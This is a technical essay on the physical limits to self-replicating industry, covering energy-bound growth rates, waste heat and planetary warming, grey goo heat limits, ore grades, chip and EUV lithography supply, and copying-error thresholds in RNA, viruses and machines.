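With current technology, energy is a much tighter limit. Binder calculated how fast the US economy could grow if robots did the work, electricity replaced fossil fuels and ordinary solar farms supplied the power. He found a maximum growth rate of 0.48 per year, which doubles output in about 17 months. His earlier figure for an economy running on solar power and batteries was similar, at 0.45. The payback time of the solar farms alone would limit growth to 0.64 per year, a doubling time of 13 months.

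An economy that kept using fossil fuels could grow at up to 1.15 per year, doubling in about seven months. If its energy were free, the rate would rise only to about 1.5, a doubling time of five and a half months, because machine tools, steel and other equipment would then limit growth. A solar power system that doubles in 16 days would therefore not make today's industries double that fast, or even in two months.

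Binder's figures of 9 to 23 days are limits on how fast the system could grow, not forecasts. They cover the energy system and the factories that build it, but not the supply chains for robots and advanced chips, which Binder thinks could be a tighter limit. Binder also assumes that all the energy goes into expanding the energy system. If half went to other uses, the 13-day doubling time would become 21 days, even without delays.

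The bounds also apply only to these particular designs, so a better design could beat them. Binder could not rule out that very small machines, like cyanobacteria, could double in several days if they used solar power where they collected it and needed no power lines or transport.

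## Thermodynamic limits and waste heat

Almost all the energy a power system delivers ends up as heat. A self-replicating system has to get rid of this heat as fast as it produces it, and the faster the system grows, the more heat each kilogram of machinery gives off.

### The minimum heat of making a copy

Self-replication almost never runs backwards; nobody has seen two bacteria turn back into one bacterium and the food that the other grew from. Such a process must produce entropy, a measure of disorder, and much of it usually leaves as heat. *Statistical physics of self-replication* (England, 2013) uses this link to derive the minimum heat that a self-replicator must release.

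Suppose that each replicator makes copies at a rate g, and that each copy falls back into its original ingredients at a rate d. In a short time dt, the chance of a new copy is g × dt and the chance that a given copy reverts is d × dt. The entropy s produced per copy is at least the logarithm of the ratio:

s ≥ ln(g/d)

One unit of s corresponds to about 4 × 10^-21 joules of heat at body temperature. If copies form 1,000 times as fast as they revert, the minimum is 6.9 units. Doubling the growth rate raises the minimum by only 0.69 units.

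Making a durable copy must release more heat than making a fragile one at the same speed. England considered an RNA molecule that copies itself in an hour by forming a single bond, which lasts about four years in water. Copying it must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and the reaction releases about 10. The same bond in DNA lasts about 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16, so this reaction could not copy DNA in an hour.

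For *E. coli*, England needed the probability that a new cell would turn back into food. Nobody can measure this, so he substituted an event he thought must be more likely, in which water breaks all 1.6 billion bonds between the amino acids in the cell's proteins. One such bond lasts about 600 years. He estimated that a cell dividing in 20 minutes must produce at least 42 units of entropy per bond. A real cell in rich broth releases 220 units per bond as heat, a little over five times the minimum. England's 2012 draft put the minimum at 75 units and the ratio at less than three, so the result depends heavily on how one models the cell's disintegration.

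In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, Kolchinsky (2024) argues that the formula cannot relate growth to decay in this way. Anything that speeds up a reaction also speeds up its reverse, so if copies mostly reverted to their ingredients unaided, they would also mostly form unaided and would not be replicators. Real copies usually decay into something else, by a process that has no fixed relation to copying. For *E. coli* cells, which die at a rate of about 5 × 10^-4 per generation, the formula gives a minimum of 7.6 units for the whole cell, while the cell actually produces about 3.3 × 10^11.

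Kolchinsky accepts the underlying link between entropy and irreversibility but objects to using observed decay rates in the formula. If that objection holds, the fivefold figure for *E. coli* depends on comparing two events that never happen. Even if the figure is right, it is not a useful speed limit. England noted that the second law of thermodynamics would allow *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster without producing more heat per copy. The speed of its ribosomes and other machinery limits growth much more tightly.

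### Size and power density

What matters more in practice is how much heat a machine gives off per second. If making a kilogram of machinery releases E joules of heat and the system doubles in time T, each existing kilogram gives off

power per kilogram = 0.693 × E / T

If building each kilogram of a system takes 100 megajoules (MJ), a system that doubles in a year gives off 2.2 watts of heat per kilogram, not much more than a resting person does. A system that doubles in a day gives off 800 watts per kilogram, and one that doubles in 20 minutes gives off 58,000.

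England's figures imply that an *E. coli* cell releases about 1.5 × 10^-9 joules of heat per division, or 5 MJ per kilogram of new dry matter. If the division takes 20 minutes, the cell releases about 1.3 million watts per cubic metre of its volume. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (Freitas, 2000) gives power densities of 100 to 1 million watts per cubic metre for living things and 100,000 to 1 billion for proposed nanomachines.

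A bacterium can tolerate this because it is small. A sphere of radius R has a volume-to-surface ratio of R/3, so at a given power density the heat flow through each square metre of surface is proportional to R. For a bacterium half a micrometre in radius, that flow is about 0.2 watts per square metre. A solid ball one metre in radius with the same power density would have to shed 430,000 watts per square metre. If it could lose heat only by radiation, its surface would settle at about 1,400 °C.

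Small machines lose this advantage when they crowd together. A cubic metre of tightly packed bacteria growing at this rate, with no way to lose heat, would reach boiling point in under four minutes. Large systems can spread out or pump coolant through themselves, but then they must also copy the pipes, pumps and radiators.

A factory that copies itself faster also produces waste heat faster. The NASA lunar factory, which takes a year to copy itself, uses 1.7 megawatts on a disc 120 metres across, or 150 watts per square metre, which is easy to radiate away. If it used the same energy to copy itself in a day, it would produce 55,000 watts per square metre, and a roof radiating that much heat would be at about 720 °C.

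### Waste heat and the Earth's temperature

People now use about 20 terawatts (TW) of primary energy. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) converts this to 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. One watt per square metre would be 510 TW, which is 25 times today's use, or 4.7 doublings.

Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming by balancing the energy the Earth receives against what it radiates:

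ΔT/T = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1

Here T is the present average temperature, 288 kelvin, and Q is the waste heat per square metre. S is the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre, and A is the fraction of it that the Earth reflects, 0.3. The table gives some results.

| Waste heat (W per m²) | Total (TW) | Doublings from today | Warming from the formula |
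|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 20 | 0 | 0.01 °C |
| 1 | 510 | 4.7 | 0.3 °C |
| 10 | 5,100 | 8.0 | 3 °C |
| 20 | 10,400 | 9.0 | 6 °C |
| 172 | 88,000 | 12.1 | 42 °C |
| 238 | 121,000 | 12.6 | 54 °C |

Balbi and Lingam chose 6 °C because one modelling study found that rapid warming of that size could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. At 42 °C, the Earth could begin to lose its oceans because water vapour would rise high enough to escape into space. In the last row, waste heat equals all the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

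Nine doublings of energy use would take about 315 years at the 2 per cent annual growth typical of the industrial era, but nine years if energy use doubled every year. Warming would lag behind energy use. At 10 watts per square metre, heating the whole ocean by one degree would take nearly 40 years, although the land and the surface water would warm much sooner.

The formula probably underestimates the final warming because it leaves out feedbacks such as extra water vapour. For regions with 1.2 watts per square metre of waste heat, it gives 0.36 °C, while a climate simulation that Balbi and Lingam cite gives 0.44 to 0.54 °C. They also report climate-model estimates that waste heat could cause up to about 1 °C of warming over the next century if energy use keeps growing at its current rate.

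Direct waste heat currently has a tiny effect on global temperature. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026) puts it at 1/36 of the rate at which the Earth is accumulating heat. In *Earth's climate continues to warm as heat accumulation reaches record levels*, Grimwood reports that total human-caused warming reached 1.37 °C in 2025. That is more than 100 times the warming the formula gives for waste heat.

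*Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) proposed a ceiling of 1,000 TW on waste heat, 5.6 doublings above today's level. At 10 million watts per cubic metre of nanomachines, this would allow only about 100 million tonnes of them to work at once, or 10 kilograms for each of 10 billion people. Such ceilings are meant to protect people and ecosystems. Many machines could work in a much hotter climate, so an owner who did not care about the damage could keep expanding the system beyond these limits.

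### Fuel, fusion and sunlight

The table applies to energy that would otherwise have stayed stored, as in coal, uranium or fusion fuel. A power station that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds three watts of heat to the Earth for every watt of electricity it delivers, because the electricity also becomes heat when used.

Solar panels mostly divert energy that would have warmed the ground anyway. They add heat only if they absorb light that the Earth would have reflected. Balbi and Lingam give the extra heat as

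extra heat = P × (A − a) / (1 − a)

where P is the sunlight that the panels absorb and a is the share that they reflect. For perfectly black panels, the extra heat is 30 per cent of P. However, P is all the absorbed light, and real panels turn only part of it into electricity.

The heat added per watt of electricity depends on the panel's efficiency and on the ground it covers. Suppose panels that reflect 10 per cent of sunlight and turn 25 per cent into electricity cover pale sand that reflects 35 per cent. For every 100 watts of sunlight, the site absorbs 25 watts more than before and delivers 25 watts as electricity. Each watt of electricity therefore adds one watt of heat, a third as much as the power station adds. Over ground as dark as the panels, the extra heat would be close to zero.

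Solar power could therefore grow further than fuel or fusion for the same warming, but it needs space. At the 40 watts per square metre that Binder's plastic film would deliver in a sunny place, 510 TW would take 12.8 million square kilometres, nearly 9 per cent of the world's land. Even if all land were that sunny, covering it all with the film would provide only about 6,000 TW, which is 8.2 doublings from today.

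### Microscopic replicators that consume biomass

Freitas calculated how heat would limit microscopic machines that turned living things into copies of themselves, a scenario known as grey goo. Such machines would get their energy from the living things they consumed, so sunlight would not limit their growth. If each copied itself in 100 seconds and nothing else slowed them, they could consume the world's biomass in about two hours.

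The calculation assumes 5 × 10^15 kilograms of biomass and 100 MJ of heat per kilogram, or 5 × 10^23 joules in all. It treats the Earth as a nearly black surface with no greenhouse effect, which gives a starting temperature of 281 kelvin. Warmed by 4 °C, this surface would radiate an extra 10^16 watts. Radiating all the heat at that rate would take 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months, which Freitas rounds to 20. A more realistic emissivity for the Earth would add about 40 per cent to this time.

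The table shows how long the Earth would take to radiate the heat at other temperatures, by the same method.

| Average surface temperature | At 100 MJ per kg | At 0.1 MJ per kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C (4 °C of warming) | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | about 4 months | under 3 hours |
| 100 °C | about 2 weeks | about 20 minutes |

The assumed 100 MJ per kilogram is therefore crucial. Freitas took it from Drexler's estimate for chemical processing without special efforts to save energy. Drexler thought that nearly reversible steps might need only 0.1 MJ per kilogram, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve this. Photosynthetic organisms take in about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon they fix, and Freitas doubted that early nanomachines would do much better than living cells.

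Freitas concluded that slow replicators would leave time for a response and that fast ones would be detectable by their heat. Hal Finney, in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that on these figures the warning would come too late. Machines that copied themselves in 100 seconds would produce 10^16 watts after converting only about two millionths of the biomass. Five or six more doublings, taking less than ten minutes, would raise the heat output enough to eventually bring the Earth's surface to boiling point.

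Finney was right that average temperature would be a poor way to detect the machines early. At 10^16 watts, the air would take more than three weeks to warm by 4 °C even if it absorbed all the heat. Early detection would require infrared measurements of particular places or sampling soil, air and water for the machines themselves. Finney doubted that satellites could detect local hot spots if the machines were widely scattered.

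Peter McCluskey objected that the machines could do enormous damage without converting all the biomass, so the 20 months is a limit on complete conversion rather than on harm.

Replicators that used rock and sunlight would add much less heat, but they would grow more slowly. Freitas estimated that they would take 2.6 years to build a mass equal to today's biomass if they covered all land and used 30 per cent of the visible sunlight. Once they had covered the land, their energy supply would be fixed, so their growth would no longer be exponential.

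### Moving industry into space

Heat that a factory releases in space does not warm the Earth. Freitas thought that growth in space was ultimately the only way around the planetary limit, because sunshades large enough to offset the heat would deprive plants of light or disrupt the climate. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, which would allow about 31 more doublings.

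A factory in space has no air or water to carry heat away, so it has to radiate its waste heat. A flat radiator at 27 °C emits about 460 watts per square metre from each side. Radiating 510 TW would take about 560,000 square kilometres of radiator, roughly the area of France. At 327 °C each square metre would emit 16 times as much, but the machinery would have to work with hotter coolant. The system could then grow only as fast as it could build radiators along with everything else.

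The planetary limit still applies to energy sent back to Earth. Balbi and Lingam point out that sunlight redirected from space adds heat just as fuel does, and so does power beamed down from orbiting panels. Finished goods also bring some heat. A kilogram arriving from the Moon at 11 kilometres a second releases about 60 MJ as it slows, roughly a ninth of the energy the NASA factory would use to make a kilogram of machinery. Importing goods from the Moon could therefore greatly reduce, but not eliminate, the heat released on Earth.

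## Mining, refining and purity data

The heat calculations assumed that a kilogram of machinery takes 100 MJ to build, but the actual energy depends on the material. Steel takes about 13 MJ per kilogram to produce, while silicon pure enough for chips takes more than 300 MJ, not counting the energy used to make the chips.

### From rock to metal

Iron ore is 30 to 65 per cent iron, so making a tonne of iron takes only 1.5 to 3.3 tonnes of ore. In a blast furnace, hot gas from burning coke removes the oxygen from the ore within hours. A second furnace burns off excess carbon in less than an hour. Binder allows 18 hours for the cast steel to cool enough to handle, which is longer than either furnace takes.

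Aluminium is more common than iron in the Earth's crust but binds oxygen more tightly. Refineries use hot caustic soda to extract aluminium oxide from bauxite ore. Smelters then dissolve the oxide in molten salt and split it with an electric current, which uses about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne of aluminium, or 54 MJ per kilogram. This takes about a day.

Copper ore contains about 0.5 per cent copper, so producing a tonne of copper takes about 200 tonnes of ore. Mills grind the ore to powder, and air bubbles in a tank of water lift out the copper minerals, giving a concentrate that is about 30 per cent copper. After smelting, an electric current moves the copper from impure plates to pure ones. This step takes about a week, because a stronger current would be faster but would make the copper grow in spikes.

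Silicon comes from quartz, which is plentiful. An electric furnace at about 2,000 °C uses carbon to remove the oxygen and produces silicon that is 98 to 99 per cent pure. This is pure enough for aluminium alloys but not for chips.

### The thermodynamic minimum

The second law of thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning an ore into a metal, called the Gibbs free energy. Splitting one mole of aluminium oxide takes at least 1,582 kilojoules and yields 54 grams of aluminium, so any smelter needs at least 29 MJ per kilogram of aluminium.

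| Material | Minimum (MJ per kg) | Present use (MJ per kg) | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 6.6 | 13 | 18 hours of cooling |
| Aluminium | 29 | 76 | a day of smelting |
| Copper | below zero | 37 | a week of refining |
| Silicon crystal | 30 | about 330 | several days of purification |

The present figures for the three metals count the fuel burned to generate electricity, while the silicon figure counts only the electricity. If we count only the energy that enters the plant, the world's best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed this. A self-replicating system could therefore save at most about half the energy used to produce its main structural metals. Saving that much would require more heat-recovery equipment, which the system would also have to copy.

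Copper's minimum energy is below zero because its ore contains sulphur, which releases more energy when it reacts with oxygen than it takes to free the copper. Most of the 37 MJ goes into handling and grinding rock and into heat losses, so copper takes more energy as ores get poorer.

### Poorer ores and scarce elements

Average copper ore grades have fallen from about 2 per cent in 1900 to 0.5 per cent today. Halving the grade doubles the rock a mine has to dig and grind per tonne of copper, but smelting costs per tonne stay the same because the concentrate does not change. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so building a second copy of today's economy would take about as much copper as people have mined so far. Binder estimates the effect on mines as follows.

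| Size of the economy | Poorest copper ore in use | Mining equipment per tonne of copper |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.5 per cent | 1 |
| Twice today's | 0.37 per cent | about 1.4 |
| Five times | 0.25 per cent | 2.0 |
| Ten times | 0.15 per cent | 3.3 |

Using similar estimates for other metals, Binder finds that poorer ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 per year. At emergency hours, that adds about eight days to a doubling time of 10.6 months. The effect is small because a fast-growing economy uses mostly steel, and iron ore is plentiful. Aluminium can also replace copper in most wiring, since an aluminium cable is thicker than a copper cable that carries the same current but weighs half as much.

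However, Binder thinks the estimates probably break down at about ten times today's economy, which is little more than three doublings. Below a concentration of about 0.1 per cent, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock instead of forming their own mineral grains, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. In his interview with Forethought, Binder argued that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier. That is reasonable for metals with good substitutes, but each substitute has to work in the machines that need it.

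Cheap oil would run out sooner. People have already extracted about half of the 3.1 trillion barrels that Binder counts as recoverable. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment by present methods would take 0.7 to 1 trillion of the remaining 1.5 trillion barrels, and a fivefold expansion would take more than remains. Natural gas could support an eight- to tenfold expansion. Coal could support far more, but burning it would greatly harm the climate. Switching to solar power avoids the shortage, but growth is then limited by the time today's solar farms take to generate the energy used to build them.

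Binder's lightweight solar design has its own shortages. The table shows each element's known reserves, meaning the deposits miners could profitably work today, divided by the amount the design needs per terawatt.

| Element | Main use in the design | Output at which reserves run out |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium | Light-absorbing crystals | 60 TW |
| Iodine | Light-absorbing crystals | 70 TW |
| Tin | Panels | 480 TW |
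| Nickel | Batteries | 540 TW |
| Copper | Cables and converters | 1,100 TW |

Binder puts the caesium and iodine limits near 100 TW. By either figure, a system that started at the 20 TW people use now would reach them within about two and a half doublings. Seawater contains far more iodine but costs more to extract it from, and crystals without caesium might also work. The panels last only a year, so the system would also have to recover these elements from old panels or mine them again.

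Motors need small amounts of dysprosium, which keeps strong magnets working when hot. To get enough for five to ten times as many magnets, miners might have to process 50 to 100 kilograms of other rare-earth elements for each kilogram of dysprosium. Ferrite magnets need no dysprosium but are only about a tenth as strong by the usual measure, so the motors would be heavier.

### Why chips need purity

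"Nine nines" silicon is 99.9999999 per cent pure, with one foreign atom in a billion. Chips need this purity because tiny amounts of other elements control how silicon conducts electricity. Manufacturers add roughly one atom of boron or phosphorus for every five million silicon atoms. At nine nines, these added atoms outnumber accidental impurities by 200 to one, but at 99.9 per cent purity the impurities would outnumber them by 5,000 to one.

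Solar cells need pure silicon for a related reason. Light frees electrons inside the cell, and stray metal atoms such as iron can trap them before they reach the wires. The purity of solar silicon has ranged from about six nines (99.9999%) to nine nines or more, and the best cells need the purest material.

Structural steel tolerates much higher levels of impurities. Trillions of atoms share the load, so a few foreign atoms have little effect on its strength. Ordinary grades contain about 0.2 per cent carbon, added on purpose, and can contain up to about 0.05 per cent sulphur.

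Refiners purify silicon by reacting it with hydrogen chloride to make trichlorosilane, a liquid that boils at 32 °C, and distilling the liquid repeatedly. They then pass the vapour, mixed with hydrogen, over glowing silicon rods, which thicken over several days as pure silicon settles on them.

For chips, the silicon also has to be a single crystal. A machine melts the silicon in a quartz crucible, dips in a small starter crystal and slowly draws the starter upwards. The melt freezes onto the starter in the same crystal pattern, and most of the remaining impurities stay in the liquid. At about a millimetre a minute, a two-metre crystal takes 33 hours to grow.

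Typical silicon plants use about 12 kilowatt-hours per kilogram in the first furnace, 50 to 60 for purification and 25 for growing the crystal, for a total of about 90, or 330 MJ. Very little of this energy is thermodynamically necessary. Separating silicon from 1 per cent of impurities takes at least 0.005 MJ per kilogram, but purification uses about 200, much of it lost as heat from the hot rods to the cooled walls around them. The energy used to make silicon could therefore fall much further than that for steel or aluminium, and solar panels would benefit most.

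### What a chip plant needs

The energy needed to make pure silicon hardly matters for chips because they contain so little of it. The analyst Dylan Patel estimates in a March 2026 podcast interview (*Dylan Patel*) that a data centre using one gigawatt of Nvidia's newest AI chips needs about 231,000 wafers, the thin discs on which plants make chips. At the standard 300-millimetre size, these would weigh about 30 tonnes in total. Making that much pure silicon takes less energy than the data centre would use in three hours.

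Chips are difficult to make because of the plant they require. A leading-edge plant costs $10 billion to $25 billion and takes two to four years to build, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States. It contains hundreds or thousands of specialised machines, which carry out thousands of steps on each wafer. Each cubic foot of its air may contain no more than 10 to 100 particles half a micrometre or larger. The plant also needs a steady supply of light-sensitive coatings and ultrapure water, gases and acids. Conversable Economist's *Semiconductors Moore's Law and Rock's Law* (2025) describes a rule of thumb that the cost of a new plant doubles every four years.

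The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print patterns on wafers with very short-wavelength light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each machine weighs 180 tons, more than the whole 100-tonne NASA seed, of which 7 tonnes was for the chip plant. A laser hits droplets of tin to produce the light, and about 18 nearly perfect mirrors focus it. The machine must align successive layers to within about three nanometres. Patel says more than 10,000 suppliers contribute to it.

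An EUV lithography machine can process about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time, so it makes about 590,000 wafer passes a year. Producing enough AI chips to use a gigawatt of power takes about two million passes, which is a year's work for about three and a half machines. Those machines cost $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the finished data centre.

### Three ways to supply chips

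A self-replicating system could import its chips as vitamin parts. This would barely slow growth while the system is small. But the industry group SEMI expects leading-edge chipmaking capacity to grow by only 14 per cent a year, a doubling time of 5.3 years. A system that began by using a thousandth of the supply and doubled every year would need all of it after about 12 years. From then on it could grow only as fast as the chip industry, and its suppliers could cut it off at any time.

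A self-replicating system could also use cruder electronics. The Economist's *AI has returned chipmaking to the heart of computer technology* (2025) reports that over 90 per cent of the world's chipmaking capacity is for the 7-nanometre generation or older, and that these chips run products such as cars and machine tools. Such chips would be good enough to control most motors and furnaces. Binder's solar design similarly uses ordinary silicon switches, because crystals of silicon carbide, the better material, grow too slowly. As a result, its converter cores are 2.7 times as heavy.

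Running AI on older chips would cost more. Nvidia's 7-nanometre A100 does about a sixth to a third as many calculations per second as its Blackwell chips at the same precision. Patel expects the gap to be wider in practice, because large models run on many chips at once and data moves much more slowly between chips than within one. On some models, Blackwell is about 20 times faster than the previous generation, although both have transistors of about the same size. New 7-nanometre designs could therefore close some of the gap, but no one knows how much. In Binder's calculation, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing adds about seven months to the doubling time.

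The remaining option is to build the whole chip industry into the system. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes robots that mine the materials, then build and run the plants that make chips for more robots. This achieves closure, but the seed has to include the industries that make mirrors, lasers and pure chemicals as well as the chip plants.

Chip plants also add long delays. Suppose a plant takes three years from the first spending to full output. An economy that doubles every year will be eight times larger by then, so it has to start building eight times as much chip capacity as it would need without the delay. If chip plants would otherwise make up 1 per cent of its equipment, total equipment needs rise by up to 7 per cent and growth slows by about the same proportion. If they would otherwise make up 10 per cent, growth slows by up to about 40 per cent.

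Doubling in weeks would be much harder than doubling in a year. Building today's US chip plants takes about as much energy as the industry uses in 235 days. Building new plants would add about 45 per cent to the energy needed per chip if the industry doubled every year, but would multiply it by 11 if the industry doubled every 16 days.

### Are chips the main limit on yearly doubling?

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* argues that chips would hold back growth. It estimates that if AI did all digital office work at ten times human speed, leading-edge capacity would grow by 17 to 18 per cent a year instead of 14, and the doubling time would fall from 5.3 years to a little over four. EUV machines take four to five months to assemble, or seven to nine including installation. A wafer can take months to pass through a plant. Because the manufacturing steps interact in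 ways that nobody can fully simulate, engineers have to run wafers, find the faults and adjust the process, which usually takes one to two years for a leading-edge plant.

The engineer thinks humanoid robots would add little because people in these plants mainly do repairs. This is a good argument about existing plants, but it does not cover robots that build new plants and expand ASML's suppliers. A system could also copy a proven plant exactly instead of moving to smaller transistors each time, which should avoid much of the tuning. The engineer calls the growth estimate a guess and applies it only to the next two or three years.

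Binder argues that an economy could afford to build extra chip plants to make up for the delays. But he noted, replying as djbinder, that his yearly doubling applies only to an economy already arranged for growth. One reader replied that chips might become the limit by the fourth doubling, if not the first. This seems plausible, because an economy has to expand its chip industry before it reaches the best mix.

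The supply of EUV machines could limit production of advanced chips, much as gear units limit production of humanoid robots. Patel counted 250 to 300 in use and expected ASML to make about 70 in 2026, 80 in 2027 and slightly over 100 a year by 2030. Demand has already made that forecast look low. In July, *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the company planned to raise output of its most important machines by about 30 per cent in each of the next two years, without new cleanrooms. Starting from 70 machines, that would mean about 118 in 2028. JPMorgan analysts similarly reported that ASML was looking at ways to make more than 110 that year, according to Insider Monkey's *ASML Eyes 110+ EUV Tools in 2028 as AI Chip Demand Accelerates*. In October, ASML said its planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would still not fully meet demand and that it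 was looking for ways to expand further (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026).

These plans show that supply responds to orders, but they fall far short of yearly doubling. To double each year from about 345 machines in use at the end of 2026, the industry would need to add 345 in 2027 and 690 in 2028, compared with about 91 and 118 under the plan. Faster machines would close part of the gap. Patel says suppliers have not tried to expand as fast as they could, because few expect demand to grow so much. Their current plans are therefore weak evidence of how much they could expand with unlimited orders and skilled machine labour.

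Whether chips limit early growth depends on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Binder's server replaces about 130 workers and draws about 12 kilowatts, so a gigawatt of such servers would replace nearly 11 million. Patel estimates that by 2030 the world's EUV machines could make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else, enough to replace more than two billion workers. On these figures, chips would not limit the first few doublings. If replacing a worker took 100 times as much computing, 200 gigawatts of chips would replace only about 22 million workers, and chips could limit growth from the start. Binder accepts that computing costs 1,000 times higher than he assumes could slow growth substantially, but he expects them to fall quickly.

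Measuring how much computing AI needs for real factory work would therefore do the most to settle the dispute. Separate figures for chip plants, lithography machines and precision optics would also help, because Binder's tables average their equipment with that of other industries. The Samsung engineer also proposed testing whether AI could help ASML increase its output from about 65 EUV machines a year to more than 200 within two years. Output would then double about every 15 months, compared with every 32 months under ASML's plan to grow by 30 per cent a year.

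## Theory and experiments on copying errors

Copying a proven chip plant saves time only if the copy works as well as the original. A self-replicating system must meet this condition in every generation, because the copies build the next copies. Errors can enter at three points. The instructions can change, for example when a bit flips in a stored design. A part can be defective even when its instructions are correct, because a tool has worn or, as in chipmaking, the material is slightly impure. A robot can also assemble sound parts incorrectly.

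### Eigen's threshold for instructions

In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen showed that copying errors limit the length of the instructions that a population can preserve. The simplest version of the argument has one intact design and a group of defective variants. Suppose that:

- The design has L symbols, and copying gets each symbol wrong with probability u.
- The intact design reproduces s times as fast as the variants.
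- Variants never change back into the intact design.

A copy has no errors with probability Q = (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL). Let x be the share of the population with the intact design, and let the variants reproduce at rate 1. Then

dx/dt = s × Q × x − (s × x + 1 − x) × x

The first term counts new intact copies, and the second allows for the growth of the whole population. The share settles at

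x = (s × Q − 1) / (s − 1)

This is above zero only if s × Q is more than 1. Taking logarithms gives the error threshold:

L < ln(s) / u

With s = 10 and u = 0.001, the limit is 2.303/0.001, or about 2,300 symbols. If the design had 1,000 symbols, 30 per cent of the population would have intact copies. With 2,000 symbols, only 4 per cent would. Raising s from 10 to 100 only doubles the limit, while cutting the error rate tenfold raises it tenfold. The NASA lunar factory's description is 272 billion bits long. If every bit mattered and s were 10, copying would have to make fewer than one error in about 118 billion bits.

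A population can survive crossing the error threshold. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) explains that the intact design disappears because variants that lose less to further errors now multiply faster. The population dies out only if even its best type leaves fewer than one good copy of itself per parent. If defective machines cannot reproduce, they cannot displace the intact ones, and only the extinction condition matters. An Autofac that makes seven copies before it wears out would need more than one in seven to work.

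### Experiments with RNA

Papastavrou, Horning and Joyce (2024), in *RNA-catalyzed evolution of catalytic RNA*, tested both sides of the threshold with ribozymes, RNA molecules that speed up chemical reactions. One ribozyme copied another, the hammerhead, which cuts RNA. The hammerhead has about 34 nucleotides (the units of RNA), and 12 must be exactly right. In each of eight rounds, the copying ribozyme made a complementary strand and copied it back into new hammerheads. The team kept only the hammerheads that could still cut.

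An older copying ribozyme copied 81.4 per cent of nucleotides correctly over a full round. By the third round, more than half of the hammerhead ribozymes it produced had at least five mutations, and by the eighth they had almost stopped cutting RNA. A newer copying ribozyme was 89.1 per cent accurate. The hammerheads it produced kept working, averaged fewer than five mutations after eight rounds, and evolved into forms that were easier to copy.

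The small difference between the two accuracies compounds with each nucleotide copied. At 81.4 per cent, only about 8 per cent of copies would have all 12 essential nucleotides right, compared with 25 per cent at 89.1 per cent. By Eigen's formula, working hammerheads would need a 12-fold advantage over defective ones to survive with the older ribozyme, but only a fourfold advantage with the newer one.

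The newer ribozyme was more accurate but produced less. Under conditions suited to each, the older ribozyme completed 18 per cent of its hammerhead strands in 24 hours and the newer one completed 11 per cent. Protein enzymes multiplied the surviving RNA between rounds, so the RNA was not reproducing unaided.

A ribozyme that copies itself would be closer to a self-replicating machine. *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand* (Gianni, Kwok and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 45 nucleotides. It makes itself and its complementary strand in separate reactions, each with a yield of about 0.2 per cent in 72 days. Since its half-life is about 117 days, roughly a third of the ribozymes would break down during those 72 days.

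Faster copying alone would not be enough. The ribozyme copies 92.6 to 94.1 per cent of nucleotides correctly, and in the team's model, working variants would then make up less than 0.5 per cent of the population. They would make up about 12 per cent at 97.4 per cent accuracy, which a larger ribozyme has reached.

### Do virus extinctions show the same mechanism?

Drugs that raise a virus's mutation rate can drive it extinct. Coronaviruses resist many such drugs because they have an enzyme that removes wrongly copied nucleotides, but the enzyme cannot remove all the faulty nucleotides that the drug molnupiravir adds.

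Tomita, Miyazaki and colleagues (2026), in *SARS-CoV-2 Error Catastrophe Under Molnupiravir*, exposed three virus populations to other mutation-causing drugs and then to rising doses of molnupiravir over ten transfers between cell cultures. Two populations were undetectable from the sixth transfer on. The third lasted to the end but had 150 mutations, compared with 38 in an untreated control. The patches of cells it destroyed were about a fifth of the normal size, and the team could not isolate a viable virus from it. They ran the experiment only once and tracked viral RNA, some of which may have come from viruses that could no longer infect cells.

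Crossing Eigen's threshold is usually called "error catastrophe", and *Viral quasispecies* describes it as a likely mechanism of virus extinction. Bull and colleagues disagree, because the threshold describes one type replacing another rather than the loss of all types. Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, add that natural selection still works beyond the threshold, favouring variants that reproduce more slowly but tolerate errors better.

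Measurements of dying virus populations mostly support the critics. According to *Mutation Induced Extinction in Finite Populations*, viral RNA levels in several experiments kept rising for a while as infectivity fell, which suggests many new genomes carried lethal mutations. *Quasispecies Theory and the Behavior of RNA Viruses* reports that heavily mutated genomes can also interfere with the copying of healthier ones. A population could then collapse without crossing Eigen's threshold.

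Defective machines could do similar damage if they kept taking parts and power from a shared supply. Otherwise, the critics' account suggests that fast growth gives some protection. When most of the harm comes from lethal mutations, *Lethal mutagenesis and evolutionary epidemiology* puts the critical mutation rate at the growth rate of the best type divided by the share of mutations that are lethal. A type that grows twice as fast can therefore withstand twice the mutation rate.

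### Protecting digital instructions

Machines can store their instructions digitally and correct them before use. The simplest error-correcting code stores each bit three times and takes a majority vote. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that the vote is wrong is about 3 × (10^-6)^2, or three in a trillion. With five copies of each bit, it falls to about 10 × (10^-6)^3, or 10^-17. At that rate, the NASA factory would average one wrong bit in about 370,000 copies of its description. Eigen's limit still applies, but with s = 10 it would be nearly a million times the length of the description. Practical codes need much less extra storage than these repeated copies.

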